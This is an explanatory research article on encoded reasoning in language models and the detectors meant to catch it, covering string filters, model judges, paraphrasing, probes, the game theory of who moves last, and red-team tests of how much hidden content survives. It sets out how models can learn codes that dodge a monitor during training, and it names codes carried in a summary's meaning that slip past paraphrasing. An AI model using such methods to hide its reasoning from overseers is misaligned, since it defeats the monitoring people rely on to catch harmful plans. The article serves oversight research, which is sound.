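# Encoders that adapt to detectors of hidden reasoning, and the risk of training against detection

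## Encoded reasoning and the detectors that look for it

Encoded reasoning is reasoning that a language model writes into its text in a form that a given monitor cannot read. Researchers and developers have come to use a model's written reasoning as a safety tool, and a model that encodes its reasoning could plan something harmful in that text without their noticing. They have built detectors for encoded reasoning, but an encoder, meaning whatever puts the hidden content into the text (a program, a prompted model or a trained one), may take the detector into account. A developer who trains a model against a detector may also unintentionally produce a model that reasons in whatever form the detector misses.

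### Chain of thought and reinforcement learning

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why hard problems force a model to write one. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by passing information up through a stack of layers. Information moves only upward, so a result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it at some point.

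People may not always be able to understand that text. Models learn to write from human language and reason in it by default, but nothing in their architecture requires them to use words with their usual meanings. As long as they do, developers can use a chain-of-thought monitor, an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block an action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

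Training can weaken the habit, and the most relevant kind here is reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that outputs that scored above average become more likely and the others less likely. If four attempts at a sum score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the first two attempts become more likely, including any features that had nothing to do with getting the sum right. When the score depends only on the final answer, as it often does, training changes the chain of thought only indirectly, through its contribution to answers that score well. A developer can also score the chain of thought itself, for instance by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a detector flags the text.

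### What makes reasoning encoded

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, set two conditions for encoded reasoning. The monitor must be unable to detect the reasoning, and the text must be load-bearing, meaning the model uses specific tokens in it to reach the answer.

Two other things can look like encoded reasoning from outside. A model may write filler that plays no part in the answer. Skaf and colleagues call such a chain of thought vacuous, and an empty one is the extreme case. Or the model may use internalized reasoning, doing the work in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it writes something bland. The extra tokens give it more passes through the network to compute, but which tokens they are doesn't matter. No one can recover internalized reasoning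 from the text alone because the text never contained it, whereas encoded reasoning is in the text and a reader with the key could follow it.

Researchers usually test whether a model uses its chain of thought by altering the text. If they change one symbol and the answer changes to match, the model was using that symbol. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, add a comparison with the same model answering without any reasoning text. Transformers can solve some puzzles that look sequential entirely within their layers, so only accuracy above that baseline shows that the text helped produce the answer.

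Whether reasoning counts as hidden depends on the monitor. Suppose a model that keeps track of a flipped coin writes "R" for heads and "L" for tails. A filter that searches for the words "heads" and "tails" finds nothing, but a person who has the puzzle at hand would probably work out the code within a few lines. The reasoning is encoded with respect to the filter, though the person would see it as ordinary reasoning in odd notation. Replacing the filter with a better monitor would reveal the reasoning without any change to the model.

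Researchers disagree about how well encoded reasoning must be disguised. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) ties it to steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that nobody suspects there is one. Schulz and colleagues reserve "steganographic reasoning" for computation inside text that appears to be about something else. They distinguish it from illegible reasoning that isn't disguised, and from messaging, where a model hides a value it already has. They therefore dispute the label "steganographic" for what Skaf and colleagues trained, which seems right as a point about the word. But illegible and disguised reasoning both meet the two conditions for encoded reasoning if the monitor in question cannot read them and the model needs them.

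As of September 2026, nobody had observed the disguised kind in a production model, according to Schulz and colleagues. This may be partly because it is harder to learn. In their experiments, models learned it far less readily than messaging or illegible reasoning, though they did learn it when the visible task left many arbitrary choices open. The lack of sightings is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for most phenomena, because well-hidden reasoning would go unseen. Without known natural examples, researchers have to test their detectors on codes that they themselves planted in models or trained models to use.

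### The prisoners and the warden

The literature on hidden messages starts from a story that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons told in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but every message between them passes through the warden, who will stop the plan at the first sign of secret writing, so they have to hide their messages in innocent-looking letters. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, report that Simmons had a real case in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were meant to transmit some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment could be used to secretly send forbidden data.

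With a language model, the monitor is the warden, and Alice and Bob are the same model at two different times. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a model communicating with itself through its reasoning. Secret communication is easier in one respect for a single model than for two separate people, who must agree on a key. As Skaf and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning can simultaneously teach a model to write a code and to respond to it.

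A warden can be passive and only read the letters, or active and alter them. Anderson and Petitcolas recall a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The exact word had evidently carried a hidden meaning.

### The main kinds of detector

The simplest passive detector is a string filter, which searches the text for entries on a list. It takes little compute and its results are unambiguous, which is partly why Skaf and colleagues chose one for their experiments. It misses any synonym that isn't on the list.

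A model judge is a second language model that reads and assesses the text, and it can take meaning and context into account. Schulz and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, score each text from 1 to 10 for content that did not serve the visible task, and they counted scores of 3 or below as covert. Anwar and colleagues object that this approach assumes hidden content will look strange. They point out that hidden content can look ordinary and that strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training.

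Statistical steganalysis compares a text with a body of innocent text and tests whether it departs from the usual patterns. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, review 60 methods of detecting hidden messages in language and find that those using large language models are still underexplored. The standard test material is film reviews, tweets and news, which are quite different from a model's chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that assembling a reference body of innocent chains of thought requires already knowing which ones are innocent.

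Paraphrasing is a defense against encoded reasoning in which a trusted, usually weaker model rewrites the text to keep its meaning but change its exact wording. It also works as a detector when researchers measure performance, since a model that does worse with the reworded text was getting something from the original wording. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used a variant in which it trains a base model once on the original reasoning and once on paraphrases, then compares the results. Anwar and colleagues note that both a drop in performance and the absence of one are hard to interpret, because a clumsy paraphrase can delete a legitimate step and some codes survive rewording.

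Other detectors examine the model's activations instead of its text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize a property of the model's internal state, such as whether the model is engaged in deception. A related technique, the logit lens, shows which word an intermediate layer would produce if the computation stopped there. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, used it to recover a good part of the English behind a model's reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. They had taught the model this cipher by fine-tuning it on translated examples, and they caution that the model's internal representation of a code that arose in reinforcement learning might be further from English.

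The last approach measures how much a text helps readers perform a task. Anwar and colleagues give the text to two readers of comparable ability, only one of whom can decode it, and call the difference in how much they gain the steganographic gap. This method requires no reference body of innocent text, but the hidden content has to affect performance on the chosen task soon enough to be measured.

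### Error rates

A detector's true positive rate is the share of texts with encoded reasoning that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of texts without it that it flags. If 100 of 10,000 chains of thought are encoded, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 90 of the 100 and also 198 of the other 9,900, so fewer than a third of its 288 alarms are real. If only 10 of the 10,000 were encoded, the same detector would raise about 200 false alarms and 9 real ones. How much these false alarms matter depends on how much trouble each one causes. Korbak and colleagues remark that even a high false positive rate can be acceptable where the model can easily try again.

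Most detectors produce a score, and moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's problem as a statistical test and worked out a limit on that exchange. Write P(x) for the probability of a text x when the sender is innocent and Q(x) for its probability when the sender is hiding something. The relative entropy between the two,

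D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

measures in bits how far apart they are, and is zero when they are identical. A warden who lacks the key and must never accuse an innocent prisoner will miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the hidden messages. At D = 1 that is half of them, at D = 0.1 about 93%, and at D = 0 all of them.

The bound applies to every rule that decides from the text alone, including string filters, model judges and steganalysis, however good they become. It does not apply to probes, which use the model's activations. Nor does it apply to paraphrasing with a performance test or to the comparison of readers, because both use evidence about how the text affects its reader.

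### Two ways for an encoder to adapt

A detector's error rates also depend on the encoder that produced the test texts. An encoder is adaptive if its scheme depends on the detector it faces, whether by design or by selection.

In adaptation by design, the encoder has the detection method, or a description of it, and the encoding scheme is designed in response. Roger and Greenblatt did this to test paraphrasing, writing encoding programs knowing that a paraphraser would reword every text before the decoder saw it. One program encoded its message by choosing among 16 introductions to an answer, and its decoder looked for the introduction closest to the paraphrased text.

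Adaptation by selection doesn't require such knowledge. Skaf and colleagues penalized a small model for writing "Heads" or "Tails" while it kept track of a coin, and during training it began to write "R" and "L" instead, though no prompt had suggested a code. Presumably some outputs happened to avoid the penalized words and still reached the right answer. These scored above average, so training made them more common. An encoder can arise this way even if the detector's makers never disclose how it works, provided that the detector's verdicts affect the reward.

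## What the encoder knows about the detector, and who moves last

A detector that catches nearly every text from one encoder may miss most texts from another that could adapt to it. A reported detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much information the encoder had about the detector, and which of the two could still be changed in response to the other.

### Levels of knowledge

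An encoder that knows nothing about the detector uses the same scheme whatever it faces. The model that Fang and Marks taught to reason in ROT-13 is an example, since they did not choose the cipher to resist the logit lens. Another encoder may know the type of detector but not its details. For instance, it may know that a filter searches for forbidden words but not which words.

An encoder with query access can submit texts to the detector and get verdicts back. A numerical score is more useful than a yes or no, because it shows when a change has made a text less suspicious even though the detector still flags it. With full access, the encoder has the detector's code, weights and threshold. It can test any number of encodings in private, and if the detector is a neural network, the encoder can calculate which changes would lower the score fastest.

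Adaptation by selection amounts to having query access to a detector without knowing its type. When Skaf and colleagues trained their small model against a string filter, every output the filter scored was in effect a query, and the answer reached the model through changes to its weights. A training run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 attempts at each prompt, collects 512,000 such answers.

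### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how the system works, and if the enemy captures one of them, an army can change the key in minutes but cannot easily replace the system.

Researchers in steganography apply this principle to the sender. Provos (2003) explains that in Cachin's model the adversary knows the encoding system completely but not the secret key. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026), a study of hidden messages in text from language models, assumes a more powerful warden. This warden knows which model the sender runs and its exact configuration, can generate honest text from the same model for comparison, and even chooses the messages the sender must hide.

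Someone testing a detector should apply the principle in reverse and assume that the encoder knows the detector. Suppose a secret detector catches 95% of the encoded texts in a test. The detector may be hard for any encoder to evade, or the encoders may not have known what to avoid, and the test can't show which. If they didn't know what to avoid, the rate could fall as soon as someone leaks the method or publishes it in a paper that ends up in a later model's training data. It could also fall without any disclosure if a developer uses the detector's verdicts in training. A high rate against informed encoders is much better evidence, because an encoder can always ignore what it knows about the detector, so knowing more should not make it worse at evasion.

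Secrecy still makes evasion harder, and a developer has no reason to give it up without gaining something in return. Kerckhoffs's principle also allows a small secret that is easy to replace. For a detector, that secret could be which of several published methods the developer randomly picks for each text.

### The order of play

How much such a choice is worth depends on the order in which the two sides commit themselves. Suppose there are two possible encodings, A and B, and two detectors with the following detection rates:

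| | Encoding A | Encoding B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Detector 2 | 30% | 80% |

Both detectors flag an equally small share of texts without hidden reasoning, and the developer can run only one of them on each text. The developer's objective is to maximize the detection rate, and the encoder's is to minimize it.

Suppose the developer commits to a detector first and the encoder then responds. The encoder uses B against detector 1 and is caught 20% of the time, or uses A against detector 2 and is caught 30% of the time. The developer's best choice is therefore detector 2, which guarantees a detection rate of 30%.

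Suppose the encoder commits first and the developer can see which encoding it uses. The developer then uses detector 1 against A and catches 90%, or detector 2 against B and catches 80%. The encoder does best with B, so the guaranteed rate is 80%. The detectors are the same whoever moves first, so the 50-point difference comes entirely from the order of play.

Now suppose the developer draws detector 1 with probability p and detector 2 otherwise, and the encoder has to choose without seeing the result of the draw. The detection rates are

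for A: 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p,

for B: 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

The encoder will use whichever encoding has the lower detection rate. Raising p increases the rate for A and decreases it for B, so the best p makes the two rates equal. Solving 0.3 + 0.6p = 0.8 − 0.6p gives p = 5/12, so the developer can guarantee a detection rate of 55% even if the encoder knows both detectors and the value of p.

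The encoder can randomize too. If it uses A and B half the time each, detector 1 catches (90 + 20)/2 = 55% and detector 2 catches (30 + 80)/2 = 55%. A developer who knows only these odds cannot catch more than 55%, so the 80% figure depends on seeing which encoding the encoder used. Game theorists call a strategy that relies on chance a mixed strategy. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

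The developer has to repeat the random draw for each text. If the developer draws only once, an encoder with query access can find out which detector it faces, and the detection rate drops to 20% or 30%. A developer who can run both detectors on every text should usually do that instead. Together they would catch at least 90% of A and 80% of B whoever moves last, though if each flags 2% of innocent texts, the pair could flag up to 4%.

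A more serious weakness of the 55% guarantee is that it covers only the encodings in the table. If there is an encoding C that each detector catches only 10% of the time, an encoder that finds C reduces the detection rate to 10%, whichever detector the developer draws. Real encoders choose from an open-ended set that nobody can list in advance. To do better against C, the developer has to build a new detector after seeing C in use, and this is probably the main practical advantage of moving last.

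When a developer trains a model against a frozen detector, the encoder moves last, because the model keeps changing and the detector does not. When researchers fit a classifier to text from a finished model, the detector moves last, at least until someone resumes training. Roger and Greenblatt also gave the defense this advantage when they let the paraphraser move second. But a classifier usually needs examples correctly labeled as encoded, which researchers have if they planted the code themselves. A developer who only suspects that a model is hiding something lacks these examples.

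### Games in image steganography

Research on images has a longer history of dealing with the order of play. Many modern methods are content-adaptive, meaning they hide a message in the parts of a picture where changes are hardest to notice, such as sharp edges and noisy textures. They adapt to the picture, but not necessarily to the detector. *Steganography using a 3 player game* (2019) describes these methods, then almost twenty years in development, as naive from a game theorist's point of view because their designers do not consider how the analyst will change strategy in response.

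The BOSS contest (Break Our Steganographic System) let the analysts respond. Its organizers published a content-adaptive embedding algorithm called HUGO and challenged participants to tell which images in a test set carried a message. The usual detectors, trained on statistical features of images, had trouble detecting HUGO's changes. Because participants had the algorithm, they could embed messages in their own images, generate as many labeled examples as they wanted, and design features around the kinds of changes HUGO makes. *Steganalysis of content adaptive steganography in spatial domain* describes one such attack and examines how much adaptive embedding helps when the analyst can work out where the changes probably are.

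According to *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography* (Schöttle and Böhme, 2015), content-adaptive embedding may not help the sender at all. The paper notes that researchers had long believed it was safer than scattering the changes at random, but had only recently begun to test it against an analyst who expects it. Past measurements suggest that expecting it helps the analyst a great deal. An analyst who recalculates the local variation in an altered image can recover more than 98% of the positions that the sender used.

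Schöttle and Böhme treat the problem as a game between Alice, who hides the message, and Eve, who looks for it. Alice changes a fixed number of symbols (pixel values, for example) in an image that she did not choose. A fair coin decides whether Eve receives the original or the altered version. Eve chooses which positions to inspect, then says which version she has. In the smallest case, the image has two symbols, Alice changes one, and Eve can inspect only one. Schöttle and Böhme justify this restriction by noting that Eve does not know the overall statistics of images, so she must rely on imperfect local rules that discard some of the evidence.

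If Alice always uses the safest positions, Eve can concentrate on them. If Eve checks only the positions where changes are easiest to detect, she sees nothing as long as Alice alters fewer than half of the symbols and keeps to the safest ones. As in the example with two detectors, each player can respond well to any fixed choice by the other, and the game has a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies. At this equilibrium, Alice sometimes uses positions that are only moderately safe, which prevents Eve from ignoring them. Always using the safest positions is optimal only when Eve cannot recover any information about which positions looked safe, or when Alice can hide the message perfectly.

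Calculating an equilibrium for real images and modern detectors is much harder than for two symbols. *Steganography using a 3 player game* describes a way to simulate the game instead. The embedding program queries the current detector and adjusts its changes, then the detector is updated, and the cycle repeats until it meets a stopping criterion. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) recounts a different game, in which the sender spreads one message over several images and the analyst pools the evidence from all of them to judge whether any contains part of it. A developer could likewise pool evidence from thousands of one model's chains of thought when none looks suspicious alone.

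### When no detector of the text can do better than chance

Moving last helps only if hidden content leaves some trace in the text. When Cachin's relative entropy D is zero, there is no trace, and any rule based only on the text flags encoded and ordinary texts at the same rate. To catch 90% of the encoded texts, the developer would have to flag 90% of the ordinary ones. In the worked example, every entry in a detector's row would equal its false positive rate, and neither moving last nor drawing at random would help.

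This result holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power. In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a computational version that asks for less. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, state it as

|Pr[D(x_s) = 1] − Pr[D(x_c) = 1]| < negl(λ).

In this formula, D is a detector, and D(x) = 1 means that it flags the text x. The text x_s contains a hidden message and x_c is ordinary, so the two probabilities are the detector's true positive rate and false positive rate. The number λ is usually the length of the secret key, and negl(λ) is an amount that shrinks faster than any inverse power of λ (1/λ, 1/λ² and so on) as the key gets longer. The condition must hold for every detector whose running time grows no faster than some power of λ. A warden with unlimited time might still detect the hidden message by trying every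 key.

Schöttle and Böhme note that perfect hiding requires knowing the distribution of ordinary material, or being able to sample from it, as well as computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible message bits. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Schöttle and Böhme study imperfect hiding. Language models make the problem easier for text because they assign an explicit probability to every possible next token, and a program can imitate those probabilities very closely.

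Recent detection tests agree with the theory. Yan and Murawaki fine-tuned three classifiers on texts from each of three language models, half of them with hidden messages. Accuracy on new texts ranged from 47.7% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three human judges scored between 46.6% and 50.6%. The classifiers were trained after the hiding method was fixed, with plenty of labeled examples, so they failed under conditions that favored them. But the only other hiding method in the comparison has the same theoretical guarantee. Without a flawed method that the classifiers could catch, it is hard to know how sensitive they were.

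Fleshman tested detectors on a secure hiding method and a deliberately crude one. The tests measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen text with a hidden message a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. With 2,000 texts of each kind from each of three model families, the strongest of four text classifiers stayed within 0.007 of chance on the secure method. It detected the crude method in two of the three families, but with an AUC below 0.6. More powerful detectors, which used the sender's own model to calculate each token's probability, caught the crude method in all three families, with an AUC of up to 0.67, but scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the secure one. Two ways of sampling text without hidden messages differed from each other by about as much.

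Another test in the same study, which counts very improbable tokens, flagged an honest sampler because rounding in a widely used piece of software makes the rarest tokens slightly too rare. A sensitive enough test will find differences like this that have nothing to do with hidden messages, so the warden has to know exactly which software produced the innocent text. Fleshman also cautions that a result near chance means only that a test of that power found nothing. Only the mathematical proof can rule out detectors that nobody has tried, and it holds only under certain conditions. For example, it assumes that the sender does not let the secret key influence how many texts a message takes. A sender who stops once the message has got through could give the warden an advantage of up to about 6 percentage points.

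### Whether the limit applies to a model's own reasoning

These proofs concern two parties who share a secret key and have a known distribution to imitate. Both conditions are doubtful when a model hides reasoning from its developer.

Even in ordinary steganography, the right distribution to match can be hard to identify. In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) wanted their texts to match natural language, whose true distribution is unknown, so they measured the match against the language model GPT-2 instead. The match was nearly perfect, with a relative entropy of about 0.00000004 in natural-logarithm units, but people found the texts that matched GPT-2 this closely less convincing as human writing. To produce texts that passed for human writing, Ziegler and colleagues had to move away from the settings that matched GPT-2 best, and those texts carried only about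 one bit per word. They would also have given a warden who expected GPT-2's usual output some evidence of a hidden message.

It is hard even to know which chains of thought are innocent enough to serve as a reference. Anwar and colleagues add that normal reasoning differs so much between models and training procedures that a reference from one model may not fit another. The lack of a reference hampers developers who want to use statistical steganalysis, but it also undermines the encoder's guarantee. Reinforcement learning does not automatically give a model a fixed standard of innocent reasoning to match. If it penalizes whatever one detector flags, it rewards texts that pass that detector, which a different detector can still flag.

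Whatever serves as the model's secret key has to be somewhere in its weights or its prompt, and the developer has both. Finding the key in billions of weights may be impractical, but the developer is still in a better position than Simmons's warden, who could not search the prisoners' memories.

In the schemes behind these detection tests, a program outside the model selects each token and can use the key to do it. An ordinary reasoning model, by contrast, only sets the probabilities, and separate software makes the random draw. To make a particular token almost certain to appear, the model has to give it nearly all the probability, even where a model that wasn't hiding a message would spread the probability over several tokens. One finished text might look normal, but a developer who read the token probabilities, or restarted the text several times from the same point, could notice that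 the output varied less than it should.

The randomness of ordinary text also limits how much an encoder can hide without changing the text's distribution. On average, the encoder can hide no more bits per token than the text's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. In Yan and Murawaki's experiments, ordinary open-ended continuations of web pages averaged 5.86 bits of entropy per token for GPT-2 and 3.46 for the larger Llama-2-7b. A careful solution to a mathematics problem would presumably leave less room, because each step largely dictates the next.

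None of these conditions makes hidden reasoning impossible, and a model can evade a weak detector with far less than perfect security. If a model met all of them, a developer would have to look for evidence outside the text, for example by measuring the steganographic gap.

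## Testing detectors with red teams that know the method

Researchers can't test a detector against every possible encoding because nobody can list them all. They can instead tell a red team how the defense works, have it build the best encoders it can, and measure how much hidden content still gets through. Roger and Greenblatt designed a test of this kind for language models in 2023, with paraphrasing as the defense.

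### Encode, paraphrase, decode

In the test, an encoder receives a user's question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer that encodes the bits. A paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder that knows the encoding scheme tries to recover the bits from the paraphrase. A judge then scores the quality of the original answer and the paraphrase.

The message consists of random bits so that the decoder can't guess it from the question. Without the quality scores, the encoder could print the bits, and the paraphraser could delete everything. Roger and Greenblatt reason that training would eliminate a model whose hidden messages spoiled its answers, so they disregard encodings that make the answers much worse.

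The researchers wrote the encoders and decoders by hand rather than training a model to hide information. At the time, models did not appear to encode their reasoning on math and logic problems, since earlier experiments had found that rewording a chain of thought made little difference to the answer. Teaching a model an advanced scheme would have taken a lot of computing power and might still have missed schemes that a later model could discover. A hand-written program can call language models as often as necessary, run long calculations, and use a secret key shared in advance between encoder and decoder. If the best of these programs hide information at least as well as any model could, the amount that survives paraphrasing is an upper limit on how much a model could hide.

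That condition may not hold. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that a model trained for a long time with reinforcement learning might exploit irregularities in language that no programmer would think of.

The paraphraser has to be weaker than the model it rewrites. A paraphraser strong enough to read the hidden message could also preserve it, so it would need its own monitor. Roger and Greenblatt mostly used GPT-4 to write the answers and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase them. But a weak model may be unable to replace what it flags as suspicious. If a program contains a large prime number, the paraphraser might identify it as a possible way to carry a message but be unable to produce another suitable prime. It also can't always determine whether swapping two lines of code would break the program.

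Roger and Greenblatt also assume that the paraphraser moves second, since a developer could train it after fixing the weights of the model whose text it rewrites. They therefore left out attacks that such training would stop, including jailbreaks, which trick the paraphraser into ignoring its instructions, and searches for answer formats that this particular paraphraser happens to leave unchanged. But they only prompted a paraphraser and did not train one, so their results exclude attacks that their own paraphraser had not been trained to stop. This omission matters most to a developer who keeps the same paraphraser while continuing to train the model, because the excluded attacks would then be possible again.

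### Counting the bits that get through

The share of messages that the decoder recovers is a poor way to compare schemes with messages of different lengths. A scheme that sends 30 random bits and succeeds in one answer out of 20 delivers more information than one that sends a single bit every time. Roger and Greenblatt therefore estimate the channel capacity, which here means the average number of bits that the decoder learns from each answer. If a message has n bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly a fraction f of the time, they calculate

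C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

The decoder starts with n bits of uncertainty, and the two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains after its guess. The guess is right with probability f. When it is wrong, the formula treats the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages as equally likely.

A 4-bit message has 16 possible values. If the decoder gets it right half the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 30, or about 2.95 bits, so C is about 1.05 bits. C would be 4 bits if the decoder were always right, and zero if it picked at random and was right once in 16 tries. For the 30-bit scheme that succeeds once in 20 answers, C is about 1.2 bits.

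Roger and Greenblatt note that this formula underestimates the true capacity, because it counts a nearly correct message as a complete failure. Suppose a decoder always reads the first two bits of a 4-bit message correctly but guesses the other two. It learns 2 bits per answer, but it recovers the whole message only a quarter of the time, so the formula gives 0.26 bits. In a safety test, underestimating capacity is worse than overestimating it. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates, one of which gives credit for messages that are only a few bits off, and report that the choice made little difference to their results.

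### How much survived paraphrasing

They tested six schemes on 256 open-ended instructions and 254 math problems. Two came from watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's word choices so that a program can later recognize its text. The other four used prompts to have the model open with one of 16 introductions, state an age that stood for the message, work the message into the answer as an invented name or acronym, or devise its own scheme for each question.

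Before paraphrasing, some schemes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterward, the capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer. Only the acronyms and the self-devised schemes exceeded 1 bit, and these reduced quality the most. Average answers ranged from about 750 to 1,300 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. For comparison, answers from the model in the watermarking tests averaged about 780 bits of entropy for the open-ended instructions and 520 for the math problems.

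The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte holds when the paraphraser sees the user's question, with instructions to keep only what is relevant to it, and a separate check penalizes answers that look abnormal. The check is needed for cases like the acronyms, which a paraphraser may leave in place if it can't determine whether they are real. Suppose an answer hides a message of n bits, and the decoder and the paraphraser each detect it with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't, which delivers about nq(1 − q) bits on average, or 7.5 bits when n = 30 and q = 0.5.

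Roger and Greenblatt then let the encoder query a check for suspicious answers. The encoder scored each of its answers and replaced those that failed with ordinary answers that carried no message. The check reduced the flow of information, but the acronym scheme still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspiciousness and only a small loss of quality.

Paraphrasing also lowered performance on the open-ended instructions by 8%, but on the math problems, paraphrased answers kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo.

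Roger and Greenblatt conclude that so little capacity makes encoded reasoning "mostly useless". This seems right for a long calculation with many intermediate results, as long as the developer paraphrases the text at several points along the way. It is less convincing for short calculations, as another experiment in their paper shows. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's own views. The model had to infer those views from a biography that gave the user's year of birth and their opinion of the president elected when they were a certain age, so it first had to work out the election year. When it learned to open with a different bland sentence for each of 18 possible years, its answers matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% with no intermediate reasoning. Opening with a randomly chosen sentence did not help. Choosing among 18 sentences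 conveys only about 4.2 bits, and a single bit for "liberal" or "conservative" would have been enough to determine the answer.

### Comparing an informed and an uninformed reader

Capacity measures how much information gets through but not whether it is useful. The steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues proposed measures usefulness by comparing an informed reader, which can decode the text, with an uninformed reader of similar ability. Each reader's gain is the best score it can achieve on some task with the text, minus the best score it can achieve without it. The gap is then

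gap = gain of the informed reader − gain of the uninformed reader,

and the normalized gap is this difference divided by the gain of the informed reader.

Suppose the text raises the informed reader's accuracy from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points, and the uninformed reader's from 45% to 51%, a gain of 6. The gap is 24 points and the normalized gap is 24/30, or 0.8, which means the uninformed reader misses four fifths of the informed reader's gain. The gap compares gains instead of final scores because one reader may be better at the task even without the text.

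When researchers test a chain of thought, the informed reader is the model that wrote it. In their main experiments, Anwar and colleagues told both readers to answer without reasoning first, so that the improvement had to come from the text.

### Codes that paraphrasing missed

To compare the gap with paraphrasing, Anwar and colleagues planted six simple codes in summaries of invented loan applications. The correct decision on each loan depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries did not state. Financial facts alone predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned a model to write summaries that encoded the nationality and to decide on loans from those summaries. With every code, the model made the correct decision 100% of the time on the original summaries.

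They then paraphrased the summaries with two prompts. They adapted the first, milder prompt from one that Anthropic had used for math reasoning. It left most of the codes intact, so they wrote a more aggressive version with explicit instructions to disrupt every possible hiding place while preserving the meaning. The uninformed reader had trained on ordinary summaries without a code.

| Where the code was | Informed reader's accuracy after mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing | Gap on the original summaries |
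|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| List format | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| Choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Neutral or skeptical assessment of risk | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The last two codes carried the signal in the meaning of the summary, and neither paraphraser disrupted them much. A researcher who relied on a drop in performance to detect a code would have found almost no drop and might have concluded that there was no code. The gap, however, was clearly positive for all six codes. Anwar and colleagues argue that no improvement in paraphrasing would solve this, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning of a text also preserves any signal in that meaning.

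The aggressive paraphraser was more effective against codes in the formatting and wording, but it also corrupted some of the content. A language model compared samples of the summaries before and after paraphrasing and flagged 16% as having lost or changed relevant information, versus 3% for the mild paraphraser. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. Such errors may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

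These results are compatible with those of Roger and Greenblatt. Each summary had to convey only one of two nationalities, which takes one bit, and a limit of about 2 bits per answer allows that. In this task, one bit was enough to raise accuracy from about 70% to 100%.

Two gaps in the table need explaining. Finances alone predict 70% of decisions, so the gap should be about 30 points, but the code in the headings produced a gap of 52. The summaries with that code were longer and more analytical than the ones the uninformed reader had trained on, and the reader approved nearly everyone. When Anwar and colleagues told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduced the gap to about 35 points. Rewriting did not help with the skeptical assessments. These included invented concerns, such as a missing credit history, that misled the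 uninformed reader, while the informed reader had learned to ignore them. Anwar and colleagues therefore regard that gap of 48 points as real.

The comparison favors the gap in one respect, because the researchers had planted the codes and so knew which task would expose them and had an informed reader that would use them. None of the six codes was designed to evade the gap. Anwar and colleagues also caution that codes arising during reinforcement learning may be messier than planted ones and easier for a paraphraser to destroy.

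### How the reader and the task affect the gap

The gap depends on how much of the code the uninformed reader already knows and how long it reasons. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to keep track of a coin using four code words, two for heads and two for tails. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the uninformed reader had learned no code words and 0.29 when it had learned two of the four. When uninformed readers wrote longer reasoning about texts with a two-word version of the code, they worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank.

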